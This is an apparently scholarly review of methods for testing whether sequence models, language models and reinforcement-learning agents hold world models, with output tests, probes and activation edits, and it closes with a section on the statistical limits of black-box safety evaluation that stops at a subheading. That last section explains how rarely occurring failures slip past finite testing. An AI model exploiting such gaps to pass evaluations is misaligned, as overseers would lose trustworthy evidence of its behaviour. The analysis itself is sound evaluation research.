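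*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirement of near-optimal performance in every case. For agents that pursue goals in a fixed environment, a low average shortfall is enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately, even if the agents choose partly at random. If an agent sees only part of the environment's state, different hidden dynamics can lead to the same behaviour on every goal up to a given length. Good performance then implies only that the agent's memory distinguishes histories with clearly different consequences for the tested tasks. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

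Nayebi also proves that even exact transition probabilities do not, in general, determine what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Suppose pushing a door opens it half the time, and so does pulling it. In the cases where a push fails, a pull at that moment might always have worked, or it might never have worked. Both possibilities fit the same probabilities, and an agent could plan well without a belief about which is true. Bellot and colleagues' definition of harm depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different action.

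The number of interventions needed is a practical obstacle. Richens and Everitt's proof finds each variable's causes by fixing all the other variables at every combination of values. With 20 yes-or-no variables there are about 10 million such combinations, and each needs its own search for a switch. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm can use existing knowledge of the causal structure to reduce the work. A tester can also describe an intervention to a language model instead of carrying it out, but the answers are informative only if the model would act the same way if the change were real.

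## What output tests have shown about sequence models

For most AI systems, nobody can write down what a correct world model would contain. Testers can do so for sequence models trained on board games or on driving directions in a mapped city, because the rules or the map give every state and legal move. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used such environments in the fullest attempt so far to judge a sequence model's world model from its outputs alone.

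They treat the environment as a deterministic finite automaton, the same kind of machine as the two counting machines. Some moves are illegal in some states. A sequence model recovers the automaton if, after every legal history, it can generate all the legal continuations and no others.

### Predicting one legal move at a time

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to every legal next move and zero probability to every illegal one. A longer continuation is legal exactly when each of its moves is legal in turn, and the model can generate it exactly when each of its moves has positive probability in turn. A model that meets the condition can therefore generate all the continuations the automaton allows and no others.

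This equivalence holds only for perfect prediction. Vafa and colleagues show how badly it can fail otherwise with cumulative Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, then (1000/1001)⁷ of the possible states, or about 99.3 per cent, have no full column. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random therefore predicts a legal move in over 99 per cent of states.

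Two different boards can allow the same moves for many turns, until a column fills up on one of them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that some continuation distinguishes any two different states of a minimal machine, but a tester may have to look many moves ahead to find it.

### The compression and distinction tests

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations, using two tests.

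The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state. For example, a taxi that goes north and then east around a square block reaches the same corner as one that goes east and then north. If the model allows "east, east" after the first history but not the second, it fails the test for this pair.

The distinction test checks whether a model distinguishes between histories that end in different states. Suppose a taxi can turn east at either of two corners, X and Y, but can go east and then north only from X. The model should allow "east, north" after a history that ends at X but not after one that ends at Y. Looking only one turn ahead would not separate the corners. Recall is the share of continuations legal from X but not from Y that the model also allows from X but not from Y. Precision is the share of continuations the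 model allows from X but not from Y that are in fact legal from X but not from Y.

A model has to pass both the compression test and the distinction test. The random Connect-4 player allows every move after every history, so it gets a perfect compression score but its distinction recall is zero.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers they had trained on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training example gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, a second on 31 million routes that were shortest under randomly simulated traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

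The models produced valid routes between new pairs of endpoints 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time. In the table below, "legal next turn" is how often the model's top prediction was legal, and "position probe" is how often a probe could identify the current intersection from the model's activations.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
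|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. It always passed when the test covered only the next turn, so its inconsistencies appear only in longer continuations.

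A model can get a compression score of 0.50 without half of its map being wrong. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled 30 continuations of one history and checked the probability the model gave each turn when it followed the other history. The pair failed if any turn had a probability below 0.01. If continuations average 50 turns, each pair gets 1,500 checks, and one failure in about 2,000 checks, occurring at random, would be enough to halve the score.

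The shortest-route models' low distinction recall may partly reflect their training data. Shortest routes never include a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so even a perfect predictor of such routes would give that turn almost no probability, and the test would count this as an error. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) similarly argue in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that training on skilled chess games does not teach a model to tell illegal moves from bad ones.

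### Reconstructed maps and detours

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes to make the inconsistencies visible. They sampled routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and followed each route turn by turn. If a turn matched a real street, their algorithm drew that street. Otherwise, it drew a false street in the stated direction, choosing the endpoint that fit as many of the following turns as possible. For the random-walk model, the map included streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

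They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the model's. This map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model did not simply have the right map and make a few transcription errors.

Their last test added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn. The shortest-route model's share of valid journeys fell from 0.99 without detours to 0.69 when 1 per cent of turns were detours, 0.08 at 10 per cent and zero at 50 per cent. The random-walk model's share was still 0.97 at 50 per cent and 0.74 at 75 per cent. When each detour was instead the legal turn to which this model assigned the lowest probability, its share at 75 per cent was 0.51.

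This test needs no probability threshold, and it measures something a user would care about. The shortest-route model's steep decline is strong evidence that its good performance depended on staying close to the routes it had seen. Vafa and colleagues regard the similar ranking of the models across tests as support for the compression and distinction tests, but later results show that the scores can disagree.

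Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained models on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. A model trained only to predict the next token scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85 per cent of journeys when 75 per cent of turns were random detours. When they also trained a model to predict its own next internal state, these figures rose to 0.71 and 95 per cent. But a model trained to predict several future tokens at once scored only 0.32 on compression and still completed 87 per cent of journeys with detours, so a low compression score does not reliably predict trouble with detours.

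Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, also improved both scores on the taxi data. They found that training a model to predict further ahead can introduce new errors. In a toy example, the only routes are A to C to E and B to D to E. A model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, which is in neither route, because C and D both lead to E. Their method reduces these errors by keeping the model's predictions of its later internal states close to the states it actually reaches.

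### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found an even larger effect of training data in the board game Othello. They tested two models that other researchers had already studied internally with probes and interventions, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic-game model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, the championship model played only 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, against 97 per cent for the other. As with the braking trolley, records of skilled behaviour give little information about what happens after other actions.

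They also gave language models seating puzzles. Three people sit in three seats, and the state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far allow. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3". A consistent model should therefore accept or reject the same further statements in both cases.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved every puzzle whose statements determined the whole arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score, 0.53. This test, too, was strict, because a model failed a pair if it gave different verdicts on any of five further statements. GPT-4 would have scored 0.21 if it had misjudged about one statement in six at random. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

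### State tracking in the models of 2026

A more recent test uses known automata but asks for the final state instead of the legal continuations. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, in which a model reads a list of up to 64,000 updates to some variables and has to report their final values. Each problem comes in four versions with updates in the same places:

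- Constant values: each variable keeps the value it was first given.
- Overwriting: an update can give a variable a new value, such as x = 4.
- Incrementing: an update can also change a variable relative to its current value, such as x = x + 5.
- Swapping: an update can also exchange the values of two variables, as when someone swaps boxes on a shelf.

The four models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all did well on constant values and overwriting. Their accuracy on incrementing and swapping declined as the input got longer, and fell to chance at between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

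Because accuracy depended so much on length, these failures are poor evidence that the models lack the rule for a swap. They show that the models cannot apply the rule reliably over tens of thousands of tokens. We also cannot tell from a wrong final value whether a model lost track early, made one mistake near the end or never tracked the updates at all.

The wording of a problem also affects how well models do. The researchers gave smaller, openly available models the same updates in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet cells and the painting of cubes. The models did much better with the format of an existing long-context test than with spreadsheet cells. The underlying automaton was the same, so a tester who had used only spreadsheets would have underestimated what the models could track.

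### Searching for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity call a chess model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves. One counterexample proves a model unsound, so they built an opponent to find one. The opponent plays white, and at each turn it tries every legal move and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

None of the 24 chess models tested was sound. One was trained by standard next-token prediction on 10 million random games. When white played the legal move to which this model gave the highest probability, the model made an illegal move in 17 per cent of games. This rose to 67 per cent when white played random legal moves, and to 97 per cent against an opponent designed to cause errors. How well the model appeared to follow the rules of chess therefore depended heavily on how white's moves were chosen.

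The method also works in environments that are too complex for a finite automaton. However, it can only refute soundness, never prove it.

### The known automaton and the threshold

Balogh and Jelasity object that the compression and distinction tests depend on an "ad hoc probability threshold parameter". The tests need a threshold because a softmax output never gives any move a probability of exactly zero. Taken literally, the definition of recovery would therefore fail every such model in any environment with an illegal move. Vafa and colleagues instead count a move as allowed if its probability is above 0.01, and they report how other thresholds change the scores. For the random-walk taxi model, a smaller set of trials gave these results:

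| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the model counts as allowing almost any continuation, so it passes the compression test easily but no longer separates different states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, and none of the thresholds they tested gives perfect scores. But the scores vary greatly with the threshold. At 0.0001, the model comes fairly close to passing all three measures, and nothing in its outputs shows which threshold is right.

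The need for a known automaton is a more serious limit. The compression test requires the tester to know that two histories lead to the same state. A street map or the rules of Othello provide this knowledge, but nobody has an equivalent for the world that a general-purpose assistant deals with. Vafa and colleagues name this as their main limitation and expect the ideas to extend to richer environments. For now, the tests can show whether a training method tends to produce consistent models in small worlds, which is only indirect evidence about a system that operates in a large one.

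### What a failed test reveals about the internals

If a model's outputs differ after two histories, its activations must differ too. Success on the distinction test therefore shows that the model holds information that separates the two states. Failure on the compression test shows that it also holds information about the route taken, and that this information affects its predictions. A model that fails the compression test could still represent the shared intersection correctly.

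In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk taxi model's activations for 146 pairs of histories from the compression test, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after each history. They also trained a probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection a turn in that direction would lead to. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the probes were right for 89 per cent of legal turns.

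The errors arose later, during the continuations. The model represents thousands of intersections with overlapping activation patterns. When a long ride is still far from its destination, which was very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the model may make a turn that is legal there but illegal at the taxi's actual location.

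Two experiments support this explanation. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the shared intersection remained readable in almost every case. When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, the score on the standard test rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

The main fault was therefore in the model's state representation, which sometimes lost track of the taxi's position, while its transition model was mostly right. The map reconstruction could not distinguish state errors from transition errors, because the algorithm tracks the taxi's true position and adds a false street to explain every illegal turn. The comparison with random errors cannot distinguish them either. A random error leaves the rest of a route correct, but a driver with a good map who is mistaken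 about her position may keep making turns that fit the wrong place. Vafa and colleagues were right that the model's outputs do not match the streets of Manhattan, but wrong to infer from this that its internal map was incoherent.

For the shortest-route model, the internal evidence agrees better with the output tests. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections from its activations, compared with 99.6 per cent for the random-walk model. But Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the right intersection 91 per cent of the time in a model of this kind, so the conclusion also depends on the method used to read the activations.

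Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, found a similar gap between outputs and internals in language models they had trained on planning tasks, such as stacking blocks in a given order. They stopped each plan partway, added each possible next action, valid or invalid, and recorded the probability the model gave it. For some models, these probabilities did not separate valid from invalid actions, although a linear probe could do so from the models' activations. One possible reason is that a model trained to produce plans gives low probability to any action that seems unlikely to come next, so a valid but pointless action may get no higher a probability than an impossible one.

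## What adaptation tests and internal evidence add

The output tests held each model fixed. A tester can also fine-tune a model (train it further on a new task) and observe how it learns. This may reveal information that its original outputs never depended on, such as the full heading stored in the four-state counting machine. Fine-tuning requires updating the model's weights but not interpreting them.

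### Learning from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on this idea and called it an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to adopt when many patterns fit its examples. Unlike other probes, this probe doesn't read activations.

One of their environments is a line of five positions. An agent starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. The histories "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The test works as follows:

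1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 histories, each labelled according to the position where it ends.
3. Record the labels that the fine-tuned model predicts for other histories.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat with new random labels, until there are 100 fine-tuned versions.
5. Check whether histories that end at the same position get the same label, in which case the model respects state. Also check whether histories that end at different positions get different labels about as often as random labelling would produce, in which case it distinguishes state.

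The test measures consistency, not accuracy, because a position missing from the examples has no correct label. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer got these scores when the researchers fine-tuned it from random weights and after ordinary training on move sequences:

| Score | From random weights | After training on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Line: respects position | 0.27 | 0.48 |
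| Line: distinguishes positions | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Othello: respects the board | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Othello: distinguishes boards | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The trained transformer's top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and 99.9 per cent of the time in Othello. Yet training on Othello moves did not make it more likely to treat two move sequences alike when they led to the same board. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the model groups boards by their legal moves. The distinguishing score for pairs of different boards was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves.

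The distinguishing score has a weakness as a measure of board knowledge. A network that represents a board square by square will tend to give similar boards the same label, which is reasonable but lowers its score when the labels are random. On a more natural task, deciding whether black or white has more discs, training on moves raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent. The model had therefore learned a good deal about the board, even if it didn't generalise as the distinguishing test required.

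### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The best-known experiment in the paper concerns gravity. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained over 99.99 per cent of the variance in position. Guessing that the planet had not moved would alone explain about 99.8 per cent, but the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's.

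They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned versions often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and its predictions at the other points were poor.

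Finally, they fine-tuned the transformer on force magnitudes from thousands of systems. They then looked for the law behind its predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three left out distance altogether. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to a simple predictor that had access to the true state, so neither the data nor the search method explains the transformer's wrong formulas.

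Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, the five samples were random draws from one test set, and a single fine-tuned model made all the predictions. When no short formula fits well, chance differences between samples can change which formula the search returns. The experiment is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the model holds several laws.

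### Changing the design of the orbit model

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own randomly initialised list of numbers, so at first it treated neighbouring bins as unrelated. In the trained model, the best linear readout of a bin's location explained only about 86 per cent of the variance, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model that represents positions inaccurately will also get distances and forces wrong. In small trials with a wave in one dimension, the model needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of positions when the number of bins doubled.

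Entering coordinates as ordinary numbers removes this problem, but small errors then build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to recover from its own errors. With the best noise level, this version predicted orbits better than the one with bins at every dataset size they tried.

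It still did not favour Newton's description. What made the difference was how many past positions the model could see. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions the pattern reversed, and the figure for force rose to about 0.999. For a short time step Δt,

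next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

A model given only two positions has to compute the acceleration itself, while one given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and extend it.

The ellipse-fitting model also made better long-range predictions, so anyone choosing by predictive accuracy would have picked the model without the precise force. An ellipse and Newton's force law both correctly describe a planet orbiting one sun, but only Newton's law would also apply to a spacecraft that fires its engine.

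The remedy relies on a simplification in Liu and colleagues' data, where the sun's pull has the same strength in every trajectory. In the original experiment, the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. A model cannot infer that mass from two positions, so the original task would need a longer context. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that linear probes show only implicit knowledge of force. Their results explain why a particular transformer failed, but being able to read the force from a model's internal state is not yet evidence that the model would apply Newton's law to a new task.

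### Reading and editing an Othello board

Researchers had already combined probes with direct changes to activations in a model trained on the board game Othello. Each move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. When they removed all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the model had not simply memorised games.

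Linear probes trained to report whether each square was empty, black or white were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different disc there. They edited the activations at the latest move, from a middle layer to the last. Editing a single layer was unlikely to work, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves and partly restore the original board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could reach,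 the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

A probe with a hidden layer might compute the board itself even if the model does not, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. They had failed with colour labels because a disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, a combination that no linear function of the two can express.

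The linear probes also made editing simple. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for the new owner to the activations. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02. The same direction for a square must produce different legal moves depending on the surrounding discs, so it can't just be raising the scores of a fixed list of moves.

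### A board kept up to date by partial rules

These edits do not show that the model computes the board by a general procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding about one neuron. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. In Othello, whether discs flip also depends on who owns them, so the rule is sometimes wrong and other parts of the network have to correct it.

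Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a short decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. The trees explained over 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer. They then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern of discs that makes a move to a particular square legal. The model's probability of moving there fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern was present, and by 0.031 when a different pattern made the same move legal. They note that this incomplete effect suggests the model has other mechanisms as well.

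Nanda and colleagues had found further evidence of this. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, simpler cues may be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler cues.

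Vafa and colleagues cite evidence of this kind to support their view that such models rely on heuristics. But a model can use a collection of rules and also have a world model. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires that simple functions can read the state from the activations, and does not specify how the network computes that state. The partial rules matter more for reliability, because a rule that covers one part of the board may fail in an unusual position.

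### Belief states in activations

The moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly. In other environments the evidence leaves the state uncertain, and a good predictor must track how likely each state is. Suppose a source repeats a 0, a 1 and then the result of a coin toss, and an observer starts with no idea where in the cycle it is. After seeing 01, the observer knows that the coin toss comes next. After seeing 10, the observer knows only that the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next symbol has even odds in both cases. But the symbol after it is certain to be 0 if the observer saw 01, and has only a 1 in 4 chance of being 0 if the observer saw 10.

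The probabilities of the hidden states make up the observer's belief state, η. If the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of printing x and moving from each state to each other state, then after seeing x the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers represent these beliefs. For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. After training a transformer on the source's output, they fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct beliefs, and the map's output reproduced the fractal. The map also worked on histories left out of the fitting. When they shuffled the pairing of beliefs and histories, the fractal disappeared.

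Another source generates two random bits, then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variance in distances between the corresponding representations in the transformer, while differences in the next-symbol odds explained 31 per cent. The transformer therefore held information about later symbols that wasn't visible in its current output. The theory of minimal predictive machines implies that a perfect predictor must hold such information.

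The theory does not determine how a network will store that information. Shai and colleagues report a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Two networks can therefore predict equally well even if only one has the linear representation. The representation also depends on architecture, because attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining information from earlier tokens, processes past symbols in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives a rule for this case, in which each past symbol adds its own correction to the starting belief instead of updating the belief step by step.

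Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the representation to update its beliefs. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) found that a small transformer's uncertainty about the hidden state matched that of exact updating to within 0.0001 bits on average, but this evidence comes from outputs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the linear result to a transformer that separately represents the beliefs of two interacting agents. It hypothesizes that these representations affect the transformer's predictions.

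For large language models, nobody can write down the correct beliefs to compare with the activations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search of one such model for groups of features arranged like belief states. It notes that this arrangement can also arise when features merely respond to different ranges of one quantity. Only one candidate group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

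### Failed tests and readable information

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that testers can infer the absence of a world model from a failed behavioural test only if they also have evidence from the model's internals or a reason to think the test fully elicited what the model can do. The taxi model, for example, failed output tests while its activations still gave the right intersection.

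This objection applies to Vafa and colleagues' smaller test of three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's positions and ten force values and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most answers were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test shows that they failed to apply it unprompted, not that they lacked it.

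A problem with the objection is that one can attribute any failure to poor elicitation. If a model fails whenever people use it in the ordinary way, they have good reason not to rely on it, whatever an ideal test might elicit.

Vafa and colleagues criticise internal evidence because probes may be able to read several different descriptions of the state from the same activations, and a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show which description the model uses. Similarly, an agent may not plan with all the information encoded in its policy.

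An intervention answers this complaint directly. If changing the encoded owner of one disc makes the model predict the legal moves for the changed board, then the model uses that information, or something closely tied to it, when it predicts. The conclusion still rests on several assumptions:

- The edit changes only what the researcher intended. A direction for "this disc is mine" might also carry information about neighbouring squares.
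- The edited activations are close enough to normal ones that the network processes them in its usual way. Othello-GPT's success on impossible boards doesn't settle this, since an unusual board is not the same thing as an unusual pattern of activations.
- The researcher has chosen the right quantity to edit. A successful edit to the board doesn't rule out that the model also uses something else.
- The use carries over to other tasks. The Othello edits show that the model uses its board to find legal moves, not that a fine-tuned version would use it to count discs.

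A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or undo the edit in a later layer.

The Othello results for and against a world model conflict less than they seem to. The fine-tuning tests measured how a 12-layer transformer generalised to new labels, while the edits examined how the eight-layer model did the task it already knew.

### Comparing a learned simulator with the world

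Many AI agents have a component that their designers intended as a world model. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang found that linear probes could read object positions and scores from two learned simulators of the video games Breakout and Pong. But a good state representation can come with a poor transition model. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (October 2026) tests the two separately.

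It calls a world model faithful if the model meets two conditions after enough observations. First, given the encoding z of the current situation and an action a, the learned dynamics f̂(z, a) must equal the encoding of what actually happens next. Second, two different states must never share an encoding, which rules out the trivial solution of encoding everything the same way.

To measure the first condition, the researchers encode the start of a recorded episode and have the model predict several steps ahead from the recorded actions alone. They then compare the prediction with the encoding of what the agent observed at that step. The share of variance explained is called the latent rollout consistency. They check the second condition with probes for positions and velocities.

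They showed why both are necessary by damaging a perfect simulator of CartPole, a task in which a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. When they added noise to the dynamics but not to the encoding, the probes remained perfect while the reward fell. When they instead added noise to the encoder, the consistency score collapsed, although the dynamics were exact and the reward could stay high. A low score therefore doesn't show which part is at fault.

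The study covered three systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple control tasks. The researchers trained each system both on the true physical state and on images. These are some of the CartPole results:

| System and input | Consistency after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97% | 83% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 80% | 5% | 865 |
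| LeWM, true state | 100% | 100% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image plus true velocities | 99% | 94% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward whether its 30-step predictions were good or nearly worthless. With image input, LeWM predicted well over 30 steps but still failed to swing up the pole, because that requires planning further ahead. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and consistency were uncorrelated across tasks.

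Velocity was hard to learn from images because a single frame doesn't show motion, but that was only part of the difficulty. In another test, LeWM received the full state of CartPole scrambled by a reversible nonlinear function, so no information was missing from its input. It solved the task after one layer of scrambling but not after two.

The abstract states that none of the systems solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. That claim is too strong for LeWM trained on the true state, which solved CartPole with almost perfect consistency, but it fits the versions trained on images better. The paper presents its results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies accurate dynamics, not as a finding about all such systems.

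### A successful controller with an inaccurate model

TD-MPC2 trained on images controlled the pendulum and the cart well, although its latent rollout consistency was near zero. Besides its dynamics model, it includes learned components that estimate rewards and the value of a situation, and that propose actions. When the researchers removed these components and planned with the frozen dynamics model alone, reward fell sharply on both tasks. But for versions with high consistency, planning with the dynamics model alone matched the original controller.

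The high reward justifies the claim that the whole system acts well on these tasks under these conditions, but it doesn't justify trusting the predictions of the component called a world model. An engineer who used those predictions to check whether a plan was safe could approve an unsafe one, and the system's record of success would not have revealed the danger.

The internal test shows that this component predicts poorly over the horizons tested, and the removal experiment shows that the controller's success depends on the other components. Neither shows that the system lacks information about how the cart moves. The researchers suggest that the value and policy networks may also contain predictive information, which would make the system's subjective model larger than the part its designers labelled as the model. Testing this would require probes and interventions on those networks as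 well.

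## How finite testing and evaluation awareness limit inference

Researchers studying TD-MPC2 could test its dynamics model separately from the rest of the system. But a tester with black-box access has only a finite list of inputs and outputs, and many systems fit any such list. Suppose a system answers yes or no to each of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits. A tester who checked a million of them would have 48,576 left, and 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ different systems would agree with every result so far.

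A finite set of test results can identify a single system only if the tester has already ruled out most of the alternatives, for instance by knowing a network's architecture and activation function. Without such knowledge, the tester can still estimate how often a system misbehaves, as long as the tests resemble the conditions of use.

### The number of tests needed to see a rare behaviour

Suppose a system behaves badly on a fraction ε of the possible test inputs, and the tester draws m of them at random. The chance of missing the behaviour every time is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). To keep this chance down to η, the tester needs about

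m = ln(1/η) / ε

tests, as Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. In round figures:

| Share of test inputs affected | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Read backwards, the table shows that after 30,000 random tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. If the system then handles 10 million requests a day, up to about 1,000 of them could still fail.

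The calculation assumes that the tester recognises the behaviour when it occurs, which is a demanding assumption when the tester is looking for a false belief. If a robot's map shows a door where there is now a wall, the robot will still take the right route whenever the door isn't on its way. The share of tests that expose such an error can therefore be much smaller than the share of buildings or maps that contain one.

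### Rare in tests, common in use

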